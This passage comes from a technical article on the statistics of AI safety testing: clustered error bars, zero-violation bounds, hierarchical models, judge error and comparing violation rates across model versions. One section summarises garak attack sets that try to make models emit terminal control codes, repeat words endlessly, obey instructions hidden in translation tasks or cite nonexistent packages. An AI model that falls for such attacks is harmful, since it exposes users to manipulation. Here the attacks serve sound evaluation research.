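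UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.scorer* describes an interval function that either uses the t distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters, or resamples whole clusters. For marks of 0 or 1, the page recommends a different function based on the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%. This function treats each prompt's average as a single yes-or-no result. The page describes the resulting intervals for fractional scores as "a little wider than necessary", but for the invented test the interval would run from 0.20% to 1.75%, about twice the necessary width.

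With clusters specified, the Wilson function uses an effective sample size unless the rate is exactly 0 or 1, when it uses the unadjusted number of observations. This exception matters because zero violations is the result a laboratory would most like to announce. If a tester turned off averaging, clustered by prompt and saw no violations in 25,000 samples of 500 prompts, the upper limit would be about 0.015%. Counting the 500 prompts instead gives about 0.76%.

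Custom code can also introduce errors that are harder to notice. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns against storing scores in a result's metadata, because Inspect keeps only the first run's metadata values instead of averaging across runs. Storing a violation flag there would discard the flags from the other 49 runs.

### Error bars in system cards

Miller suggests that results tables give the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error beside each score. For repeated sampling, a reader would also need the number of samples per prompt.

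The results table in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives violation rates to two decimal places without intervals. The rate for harmful chat requests is 0.00. When the user's message includes a jailbreak, the rate is 0.01 for one configuration of the model and 0.02 for another. A reported rate of 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%, and the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 could come from a few prompts or from hundreds.

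The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes the factual accuracy score of Claude Mythos 5.1 as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars", without naming the unit used to compute them. The unit also matters for the harmless-response rate of Claude Fable 5.1, which is 94.67% ± 0.73 points. That margin corresponds to about 3,600 independent replies if it is a 95% interval, or about 950 if it is one standard error. If the test translates the same requests into its seven languages, the request is the natural cluster, as in MGSM, and an interval that treats replies as independent would probably be too narrow.

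The choice of prompts also limits what an error bar covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* says that its main safety test is built around cases that earlier models handled poorly, and that the test's error rates don't represent average traffic. Even a correctly clustered interval for this test applies only to other prompts that OpenAI might have picked in the same way.

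## Bounds when few prompts or none produce a violation

Suppose the laboratory tests another model on 500 new prompts, again with 50 samples each, and the judge finds no violations in the 25,000 replies. The measured rate is 0%, but the laboratory needs to know how high the true rate could be.

### The rule of three

If n samples are independent and each has probability p of being a violation, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

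(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. No violations in 520 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. These bounds are one-sided; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.

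Finding no violations is weak evidence when violations are rare. Kaur calculates that a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% would complete 520 independent trials without a violation 59% of the time.

### 25,000 clean samples from 500 prompts

The rule gives an upper bound of 0.012% when applied to all 25,000 samples. This bound is wrong for the population of prompts because the laboratory drew only 500 prompts.

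Suppose again that a fraction f of prompts is risky, each with violation probability q, and the rest never violate. If q is 0.3, a risky prompt almost always produces a violation within 50 samples, so 500 prompts without a violation mean that the laboratory drew no risky ones. The rule of three then bounds f at 3/500, or 0.6%. The violation rate is fq, so it could be as high as 0.18%, fifteen times the naive bound.

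For other values of q, the 0.6% bound applies to f × (1 − (1 − q)^50), the chance that a prompt shows at least one violation.

| Violation probability of a risky prompt | Upper bound on the share of risky prompts | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.012% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 10% | 0.60% | 0.060% |
| 30% | 0.60% | 0.18% |
| 100% | 0.60% | 0.60% |

The naive bound is nearly right if risky prompts rarely produce violations, but it is fifty times too low if they produce one in every sample. The 0.6% bound in the last row holds however the probability of a violation varies across prompts, because the first sample from each of the 500 prompts gives 500 independent trials with no violations, and the rule of three applies to those. The other 49 samples per prompt can lower the bound only if the laboratory assumes something about how violations cluster.

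Kaur notes that clustering always makes a test with no violations more likely for a given violation rate. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 250 is risky, the violation rate is 0.12%, yet 13% of tests produce no violations. With 25,000 independent samples at the same rate, the chance of no violations would be less than one in ten trillion.

The naive bound is valid for a fixed prompt set, however, so the average violation probability of these 500 prompts is below 0.012% with 95% confidence.

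### Where the correlation can come from

A test with no violations can't show which row of the table applies. The formula for the intraclass correlation divides zero by zero, and every correlation from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well if the violation rate is low enough.

When no prompt produces a violation, clustered standard errors and the bootstrap over prompts give an interval of zero width. Corrections for few clusters don't widen it, because they use the same zeros. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning under safety limits, notes that a sample with no variation can come from a distribution whose average exceeds the limit. A valid interval must therefore have some width even when the observed variance is zero.

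The laboratory has to assume a correlation or estimate one from other data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested estimating it from other data, but for correct answers rather than violations. In one experiment, a small model answered 100 maths problems built from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time, and intervals from a bootstrap over templates contained it 85% of the time. Qiu then estimated the correlation from problems based on 15 other questions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% of the time. On a coding benchmark with all 40 tasks from one source, the bootstrap intervals never contained the true score, while the widened intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

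When a test finds no violations, widening the interval doesn't work, because any multiple of a zero-width interval is still zero. The borrowed correlation has to be used to adjust the sample size instead. That correlation may also be wrong for the new model. Qiu warns that it is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark, and on the coding benchmark it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most submissions. A laboratory that uses the figure from its previous model assumes that retraining hasn't changed how violations cluster.

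### Exact intervals on prompts

The simplest usable method counts prompts instead of samples. The tester marks each prompt 1 if any of its samples is a violation and 0 otherwise, then calculates an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the share of prompts marked 1. With k violating prompts out of K, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the share at which k or fewer violating prompts would turn up only 5% of the time. When k is zero, this bound is about 3/K, which is known as the rule of three.

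The tester multiplies this by the violation probability of a risky prompt to get a bound on the violation rate. The table below assumes that each violating prompt produced 15 violations in 50 samples and that all risky prompts have a violation probability of 0.3. The normal bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, calculated from the prompt averages.

| Violating prompts out of 500 | Measured rate | Normal upper bound | Exact upper bound on the share of risky prompts | Exact upper bound on the rate |
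|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.60% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.95% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.26% | 1.25% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 0.18% | 0.35% | 1.54% | 0.46% |
| 4 | 0.24% | 0.44% | 1.82% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.30% | 0.52% | 2.09% | 0.63% |

The normal bound is too low in every row, though by a smaller proportion as more prompts violate. The exact bound on the rate may also be too low, because risky prompts that the laboratory didn't draw may violate more often than the ones it found. A cautious tester would therefore also report the bound on the share of risky prompts, which is at least as high as the bound on the violation rate under any assumption about q.

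### Exact intervals on an effective sample size

Survey statisticians use a method that works directly with the rate. Korn and Graubard proposed it in 1998, in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, for surveys that sample people in clusters. Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, describes the version that the US National Center for Health Statistics uses to decide which percentages are reliable enough to publish. Applied to prompts, it has four steps:

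1. Divide p̂(1 − p̂) by the squared clustered standard error to get the effective sample size.
2. Reduce it slightly to allow for the limited number of clusters.
3. Multiply it by p̂ to get an effective number of violations.
4. Put both numbers into the exact binomial formula, which also accepts fractions.

When three prompts produce 15 violations each, the effective sample size is about 1,660, and the effective number of violations falls from 45 to about 3, roughly the number of violating prompts. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.04% to 0.53%, and the normal interval from −0.02% to 0.38%.

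The method fails when p̂ is zero, because step 1 divides zero by zero. The health statistics version then uses the actual number of observations as the effective sample size, as Inspect's Wilson function does. In Ward's example, none of 376 doctor visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure, and the upper limit was 0.98%. Another subgroup in the same survey had 440 visits but an effective sample size of 119. If the 376 visits had the same design effect, the upper limit would be about 3.6%. Under the agency's standards, a statistician reviews such zeros.

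A single violation causes nearly the same problem. If one sample out of 25,000 is a violation, step 1 gives an effective sample size of almost exactly 25,000, because one violation can't show whether violations come in groups.

When a test finds no violations, the tester can calculate the design effect from an assumed correlation and apply the rule of three to the effective sample size. The last column below gives the bound from a beta-binomial model with the same correlation.

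| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| 0.06 | 6,350 | 0.047% | 0.026% |
| 0.3 | 1,590 | 0.19% | 0.077% |
| 0.63 | 780 | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |

The values 0.06 and 0.63 are the lowest and highest correlations that Feng and colleagues' fits implied for repeated attacks on harmful requests. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for correct answers by AI agents. Nobody has shown that either range applies to a model with almost no violations, so it makes sense to report the bound for several correlations.

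When a test finds no violations, a bound based on the effective sample size is safer than one from a beta-binomial model, although it is no longer exact. Kaur advises against the effective-sample-size method because the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model or a similar method instead. But the beta-binomial bound depends on the shape of the distribution, which can't be checked from the data. In the population with one risky prompt in 250, the correlation is about 0.3 and the true rate is 0.12%. Whenever a test of this population finds no violations, the beta-binomial bound of 0.077% is too low, while the effective-sample-size bound of 0.19% is high enough. A population with only risky and perfectly safe prompts is the worst case, since no other distribution with the same rate and correlation produces a test without violations more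 often.

### Bayesian bounds and their priors

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs before seeing the data. If the prior for the share of risky prompts is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and all 500 tested prompts are clean, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters a and b + 500. Its 95th percentile is the upper bound.

| Prior for the share of risky prompts | Upper bound after 500 clean prompts |
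|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), which treats all shares as equally likely | 0.60% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common default called the Jeffreys prior | 0.38% |
| Beta(1, 1001), equivalent to 1,000 earlier clean prompts | 0.20% |
| Beta(0.1, 1), which puts half its weight below 0.1% | 0.12% |

With different priors, the same clean test gives bounds that differ by a factor of five. Many violations would soon outweigh these priors, but a clean test only rules out high values, so the prior determines how probability is spread over the low ones. The third prior might come from a test of the previous model. Using it assumes that the new model is as safe as the old one, which may be what the laboratory wants to find out.

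To bound the violation rate itself, the tester also needs a prior for the correlation. Bowyer and colleagues provide a model for clustered questions with priors for both the average rate and the correlation. The prior for the average rate is uniform between 0 and 1. The beta distribution's α + β, which sets how alike the clusters are, follows a gamma distribution with mean 1, so the median correlation is 0.59. For 500 clean prompts with 50 samples each, the upper bound is about 0.33%. Raising the mean of α + β to 10 while keeping the gamma distribution's shape lowers the median correlation to 0.13 and the bound to about 0.20%.

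Their published code draws too few samples for a safety test with no violations. It draws 10,000 pairs of values from the prior and weights each pair by how well it explains the data. Almost all the pairs have violation rates far too high to fit such a test, so the weighted sample has an effective size of only about 14. A million draws would give a stable answer.

### How normal intervals perform in small tests

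Bowyer and colleagues built this model as part of a broader argument against normal-approximation intervals. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) at each rate, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

With independent questions, the normal and bootstrap intervals had lower coverage than intended at every sample size. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, some models' normal intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues' formula gives a normal interval that extends below zero when 500 independent trials produce one to three violations.

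For clustered questions, only the Bayesian model reached the intended level. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such questions, and they didn't test Korn and Graubard's. They tested the Bayesian model on data that didn't match its prior, but the most extreme fixed success rate was 95%, equivalent to a violation rate of 5%. It is therefore unclear how well the model's intervals work at a violation rate of 0.1%.

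Miller recommends normal intervals and Bowyer and colleagues reject them, but they agree that these intervals work when a test has enough questions. Miller's justification requires many questions, and his examples are capability tests with 164 to 9,622 questions and scores mostly between 60% and 90%. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for tests with thousands of questions. They decline to name a safe minimum, because it depends on the test, and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

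A safety test with 5,000 prompts would count as large by either standard, but a normal interval would still be unreliable if only two of the prompts produced violations.

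## Hierarchical models of prompts, prompt families and judges

The intervals so far describe a single violation rate. A tester may also want to know which prompts are risky, whether the risk comes from the request or its wording, and how much of the result comes from the judge. A hierarchical model estimates all of these together by giving each level of the test its own random variation.

### A logistic model with random effects

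Most such models work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because log-odds can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9.

Suppose a laboratory runs an old and a new version of a language model on the same prompts, which belong to prompt families. For prompt i in family f, the model is

log-odds of a violation = μ + δx + a_f + b_i

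Here x is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. μ is the log-odds for a typical prompt under the old version, and δ, the version coefficient, is the change under the new one. The family effect a_f measures how much family f differs from a typical family, and the prompt effect b_i measures how much prompt i differs from the rest of its family. Both are random effects, modeled as draws from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_f and σ_b, which are estimated from the data. Given a prompt's violation probability, its count of violations is binomial.

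Suppose μ is −4.6, σ_f is 1.6 and σ_b is 1.2. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2. The median prompt then has a violation probability of 1%, and 95% of prompts lie between about 0.02% and 34%. Samples from the same prompt share both a_f and b_i, so they resemble each other more than samples from two paraphrases of one request, which share only a_f.

### Partial pooling

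A prompt with 1 violation in 5 samples and a prompt with 100 in 500 both have an observed violation rate of 20%, but the first result could easily be luck. A hierarchical model allows for this through partial pooling, which pulls each prompt's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the prompt has fewer samples.

To see how it works, suppose that each prompt is the only one in its family. The most probable log-odds θ for a prompt with y violations in m samples then satisfies

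y − mp = (θ − μ)/σ²

where p is the probability that corresponds to θ, and σ is the combined standard deviation of 2. The left side is the number of violations beyond what p predicts. The right side grows as θ moves away from the typical prompt. At the observed rate the left side is zero, so the solution lies somewhere between the observed rate and the typical prompt's 1%.

| Violations | Observed rate | Estimate after partial pooling |
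|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 8.7% |
| 100 in 500 | 20% | 19.8% |
| 0 in 5 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0 in 500 | 0% | 0.1% |

Ranking prompts by observed violation rate will put many prompts with few samples near the top by chance. Partial pooling corrects for this. In a family with several prompts, it moves each prompt's estimate towards the family's average, and the family's average towards the overall average. The model can therefore predict a high violation probability for a new paraphrase of a request whose other paraphrases often produce violations.

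### What the version coefficient measures

The version coefficient δ is the change in the log-odds of a violation on a given prompt, not the change in the violation rate. If δ is −0.69, the new version has half the odds of a violation on every prompt, but the change in probability depends on how likely a violation was on that prompt under the old version.

| Old probability | New probability | Relative fall |
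|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 41% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 9% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1% |

High-probability prompts contribute most to the violation rate, and the change reduces their probabilities by the smallest proportion. In the illustration above, the overall rate therefore falls from 4.4% to 2.6%, a reduction of 42% instead of 50%. The original rate is far above the typical prompt's 1% because a few risky prompts raise the average.

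To convert the coefficient into a change in the violation rate, the tester can average over prompts:

1. Draw many family and prompt effects from the fitted normal distributions.
2. Calculate each simulated prompt's violation probability under both versions.
3. Average the probabilities for each version and subtract one average from the other.

For a fixed prompt set, the estimated effects of the tested prompts replace the random draws in step 1. Repeating the calculation for many plausible values of μ, δ and the standard deviations gives an interval for the change.

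A common shortcut divides δ by √(1 + 0.346σ²) to approximate the change in the log-odds of the average rate. In the illustration, it gives a fall of 0.45, while full averaging gives 0.56. The shortcut is least accurate for rare outcomes, so it is a poor choice for violations.

The model above also assumes that every prompt's log-odds change by the same amount, but retraining may reduce violations on some prompts and increase them on others. To allow for this, the tester can add a second random effect for each prompt that applies only to the new version. δ is then the average change in log-odds across prompts, and it can have the opposite sign to the change in the overall violation rate. Suppose that 99 of 100 prompts improve from 0.1% to 0.05% while the last worsens from 1% to 30%. The average change in log-odds is −0.65, which corresponds to the odds almost halving, but the overall violation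 rate more than triples, from 0.11% to 0.35%.

### The HiBayES framework

The UK's AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a general toolkit for such models. It reads the logs that Inspect produces. In the paper introducing the toolkit, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that simple averages and t-tests discard the nested structure of test data. The paper's three worked examples all score correct answers instead of violations.

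In the first case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains' rates.

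Luettgau and colleagues describe the pooled figure as an overestimate, but it is a different kind of average, giving equal weight to each question, while the other figure gives equal weight to each domain. They also warn that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals, but this compares one standard error with a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for coding would run from 44% to 50%, practically the same as the model's.

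The second case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four sets of questions, with effects for the language model, the domain and the question set. It finds the same two differences as t-tests do. Both cases use only one answer per question, with no repeated samples.

Repeated samples matter in the third case, which covers four language models on GAIA, the 165-question agent test. The models made about ten attempts per task at each level of reasoning effort, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks they either always passed or always failed. A hierarchical model with a beta-binomial distribution for the counts predicted the data better than one with a binomial distribution, according to WAIC, a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

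Both versions already included an effect for each task, shared by all four language models, so the beta-binomial version's advantage suggests that tasks also varied in ways specific to one language model or effort level. Violations could vary in the same way, since Mishra and colleagues found that the prompts on which different models fail overlap only partly.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two language models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for small tests, because the interval from a tiny test is so wide that it contains almost any other.

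### Clusters inferred from the text of the prompts

To model a family effect, the tester must know which prompts belong together. Public prompt collections may not include this information. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the text. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and group nearby prompts.

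Their method treats the number of clusters as unknown and draws it from a broad prior. It then groups the prompts into that many clusters and weights the grouping by how well it explains the observed counts. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability, which has a uniform prior. The overall success rate is the unweighted average of the clusters' success probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of attacks from garak, a public tool that scans language models for weaknesses. The attacks are meant to make a model print raw terminal control codes, repeat a word forever, obey an instruction hidden in a translation task, or write code that uses packages that don't exist. Two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered every prompt 25 times. The table shows the average error in predicting Mamba's results on held-out prompts, apparently in percentage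 points.

| Attack set | Prompts | Error with one rate for all prompts | Error with inferred clusters | Error with human-labelled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | 58 | 45.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Repeated word | 36 | 22.0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Hidden instruction | 64 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 18.9 |
| Invented packages | 64 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

The reductions range from 4% to 73%, and those for Pythia fall within that range. In most cases, the inferred clusters did nearly as well as the human labels. Llewellyn and colleagues also estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

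These gains are in predictions for individual prompts, not in the accuracy of the overall rate. The researchers also split the data so that held-out prompts would usually have related prompts in the remaining data, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a new kind of attack.

The overall rates moved less, though enough to affect a comparison. On the control-code attacks, the plain averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. With inferred clusters, the estimates were 26% and 24%, so the gap shrank from 10 percentage points to 2. Part of this change comes from weighting each cluster equally, rather than each prompt. That makes sense if a tester happened to write ten versions of one attack and two of another, but not if the number of prompts per attack reflects how often each attack occurs.

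The method's intervals need the same care. For Mamba on the control-code attacks, the interval shrank from 22%–40% to 24%–28%, although the method counts fewer independent prompts. The interval is for a fixed prompt set, because the method averages over the clusters in the test and doesn't allow for the chance that another test would contain different ones.

The assumption that all prompts in a cluster share one probability is also too strong for many harmful requests, given how much Angell and colleagues' rewrites changed the probability of a harmful reply. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption, which can be done with a logistic model that includes an effect for each prompt within its family.

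### Variance from phrasing, temperature and the judge

A judge that grades the replies adds its own variation. Messing (2026) measured this variation for safety judgments in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. He ran 36 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, on four language models, which gave 141 usable pairs of prompt and reply. Three judges graded each pair as safe or unsafe under every combination of five phrasings of the grading instructions and three settings of the judge's own temperature. Each judge repeated every combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 ratings.

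Messing fitted a model with random effects for the pair, the phrasing and their interactions with each other and with the judge and temperature. The interaction between pair and judge accounted for the most variance (44%), which means the judges disagreed mainly about which particular replies were unsafe. Differences between pairs accounted for about 18%. Phrasing and temperature each accounted for less than 5%, but a language model wrote the alternative phrasings, so human-written ones might differ more.

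These shares depend on the scale. Messing used a linear model of the 0-or-1 marks because it makes it simple to calculate how precision would change with more judges or items. On the log-odds scale, the pair-and-judge interaction's share rises from 44% to 87%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and log-odds stretch differences between small probabilities. A move from 0.01% to 1% counts about as much as a move from 1% to 50%. Messing warns that the percentages don't carry over to tests with other violation rates.

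He also checked how often 95% intervals contained the value they were meant to estimate. For the safety judgments, intervals that ignored variation from the phrasing and the judge contained it 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included this variation. In a second experiment, where judges rated political ideology on a five-point scale, the figures were 49% and 93%. His simulations show that the intervals that ignore this variation miss the value more often as a test gains items, because adding items shrinks only the part of the variance that they include.

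Even the better intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because Messing's published model has effects only for the pair and its hazard category, although up to four pairs come from the same prompt. The intervals also estimate an average over judges and phrasings, which can be wrong if the judges share a bias.

### Repeated ratings and panels of judges

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that a judge's repeated ratings of the same item are strongly correlated, so asking the same judge again does little to correct its mistakes. The judges in that study decided whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, so the correlations may differ for harmful content.

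Because of this correlation, a standard method for estimating a judge's errors without human labels also fails. A latent class model treats the correct label as unknown and infers the judge's error rates from the pattern of repeated ratings. If the ratings were independent given the true label, a judge that sometimes erred would give mixed ratings. But when a judge makes the same mistake in all ten ratings, they look the same as ten correct ones.

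*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* compared this method with human labels in 42 settings, and the method underestimated the total error rate in all of them. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from the human labels. A beta-binomial version, which adds one parameter for the correlation, produced intervals that contained this value 90% of the time on the easier, balanced part of the benchmark. This version generally needs at least five ratings per item to separate the correlation from the error rates.

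Different judges provide more information than repeated ratings do, but far less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. The effective-sample-size formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

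All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. People often disagreed about these questions too, so judges might do better on clear cases of harmful content.

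Messing recommends adding judges, while Kohli finds that more judges hardly help. These results are more compatible than they seem. With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, three judges are worth 1.7 independent votes, so going from one judge to three is a real gain, but going from three to nine adds only about half a vote. Messing's analysis measures disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make.

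### When a judge's mistake looks like a risky prompt

Suppose the laboratory tests a language model that never violates, again with 500 prompts and 50 samples each. One prompt asks for the history of a chemical attack, and the judge marks 90% of the model's harmless answers as violations because of their topic. The laboratory records 45 violations in 25,000 samples, all from that prompt, for a rate of 0.18%. It cannot tell from the counts whether the judge is wrong or the model violates on that prompt nine times out of ten.

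If prompt i has violation probability p_i, and the judge misses a share g_i of its violations and wrongly flags a share h_i of its harmless replies, the probability that a sample gets marked as a violation is

r_i = p_i(1 − g_i) + (1 − p_i)h_i

Only r_i can be estimated from the counts. If a judge wrongly flags the same share of replies to every prompt, its false alarms add no clustering. If the share varies between prompts, that variation adds to the measured intraclass correlation. In the example, p_i is zero for every prompt, so the judge causes all of the clustering.

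A clustered standard error or a prompt effect will widen the interval here but won't correct the estimate. More samples from the prompt and repeated ratings by the same judge would only seem to confirm the wrong estimate. A person, or a judge from a different family, would have to read some of the replies. This takes little work for flagged prompts because there are usually few of them. The second reader would also have to check a random selection of unflagged replies to find violations that the first judge missed.

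The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes statistical models with a term for the grader, so that one analysis estimates both the language model's performance and the difference between human and automated grading. To capture a grader's mistakes on particular prompts, the tester would also add an effect for each combination of grader and prompt. This requires at least two graders for the same replies, because with only one, the extra effect can't be separated from the prompt effect b_i.

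### Priors, convergence and prompts that never violate

Hierarchical models need more choices and more checking than an average over prompts. A Bayesian version requires priors for μ, δ and every standard deviation. The HiBayES examples give the overall log-odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its weight on rates between 12% and 88%. That is reasonable for a test of ability but not for rare violations. After 500 independent prompts without a violation, the most probable log-odds in a simple model with this prior would correspond to a rate of about 0.9%, above the rule-of-three upper bound of 0.6%. Luettgau and colleagues advise testers to check what their priors imply before fitting the model, which would reveal this problem.

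Software usually fits Bayesian models by simulation. It runs several chains, each of which moves through plausible parameter values, and the results are valid only if the chains converge to the same distribution. HiBayES runs four chains and reports several checks, including a statistic called R-hat that should be close to 1. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 14 of 182 fits needed a longer run and one never converged.

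Messing notes that non-Bayesian software often estimates a small variance as exactly zero, and that its 95% intervals can have coverage of only 80% to 90% when a variance component is based on just three phrasings.

A normal distribution for prompt effects fits poorly when most prompts never violate. In the laboratory's original test, 2% of prompts had a violation probability of 0.3 and the rest had a probability of zero. A normal distribution on the log-odds scale can match both the 0.6% violation rate and the 2% of prompts with a violation in 50 samples, but only if its standard deviation is about 9. The median prompt would then have a violation probability below 1 in 10 billion. Roughly a quarter of the violating prompts would violate more than half the time, although none in the test do. About 7% of all prompts would produce a violation within 10,000 samples, compared with the true share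 of 2%.

A prior that suits other tests can make the fit worse. The HiBayES example for GAIA uses a prior with a scale of 0.5 for the standard deviation of its task effects, and a standard deviation of 9 is 18 times that scale. With only about ten violating prompts in the data, such a prior would pull the estimate far below 9. A zero-inflated or mixture model can fit better, but it adds parameters that are very hard to estimate from a few violating prompts.

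The estimate of the version coefficient δ can also be infinite. If the old version produced violations on three prompts and the new version produced none, the best-fitting δ is negative infinity. Ordinary software then reports a huge coefficient with a huge standard error, while a Bayesian model gives a finite estimate whose size depends largely on the prior.

Some testers avoid Bayesian models for general use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats toolkit, chooses frequentist methods, though it acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals supports the Bayesian approach. For a plain violation rate, averaging over prompts is simpler. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the tester needs estimates for individual prompts or wants to separate the effects of families, wordings and judges.

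## Testing whether the violation rate has changed

Suppose the laboratory's old model had a violation rate of 0.6% on 500 prompts, and its new model has a rate of 0.8% on another 500 freshly drawn prompts. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the true rates were equal. But that test treats all 25,000 samples from each model as independent. Using the prompt as the unit when calculating standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.5, so there is no evidence of a change.

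### Three updates that leave the rate unchanged

The two-proportion test divides the difference between the measured rates by a binomial standard error:

z = (p̂_new − p̂_old) / √( 2p̄(1 − p̄)/n )

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates and n is the number of samples per version. The difference counts as a change when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the samples are independent and the true rates are equal, z has a standard deviation of 1, and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time.

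If the true variance of the difference is λ² times the binomial variance, z has a standard deviation of λ instead. The normal approximation then gives a false-alarm rate of

Pr( |Z| > 1.96/λ )

where Z is a standard normal variable. The value of λ depends on what happens to the prompts between the two tests. In each of the following situations, the population's violation rate is 0.6% before and after the update, and the laboratory takes 50 samples from each of 500 prompts.

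- Fresh prompts: the laboratory draws a new set of 500 prompts for the new version.
- Same prompts, same risks: the laboratory reuses its prompts, and the update leaves every per-prompt violation probability unchanged.
- Same prompts, reshuffled risks: the laboratory reuses its prompts, but the update changes which ones are risky. In the population, 2% of prompts are still risky, but a prompt's old status says nothing about its new one.

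Two of these three situations have the same false-alarm rate, which is far above 5%, and the third has a rate below 5%. Readers may want to work out which is which, and why, before reading on.

With fresh prompts, both measured rates have the design effect of 15.5 calculated earlier, so λ = √15.5 = 3.94 and 1.96/λ = 0.50. A standard normal variable lies more than 0.50 from zero 62% of the time, so the test raises a false alarm in 62% of comparisons. A difference of about 0.135 percentage points is enough for statistical significance. Each risky prompt adds 0.06 points, so three extra risky prompts in one of the two sets are usually enough. The difference between the two sets' numbers of risky prompts has a standard deviation of 4.4, so a gap of three or more is common.

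When the prompts and their risks both stay the same, the variation from sampling prompts cancels out, because both versions are tested on the same ten or so risky prompts. The remaining variance comes only from the randomness of the replies and is 1 − ρ, or 0.704, of the binomial variance. Now λ is 0.84 and 1.96/λ is 2.34, so false alarms occur only 2% of the time. The naive test is too conservative in this case and will miss some real changes.

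Reusing the same 500 prompts doesn't help if the update randomly changes which prompts are risky. The number of risky prompts under the new version is then independent of the old number, so the difference between versions varies as much as it would with fresh prompts, and the false-alarm rate is again 62%.

Drawing more samples per prompt raises the false-alarm rate, because it shrinks the binomial standard error but not the variation between prompts. With fresh prompts, the rate is 31% at 10 samples per prompt and 91% at 1,000.

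### How much the risks move between versions

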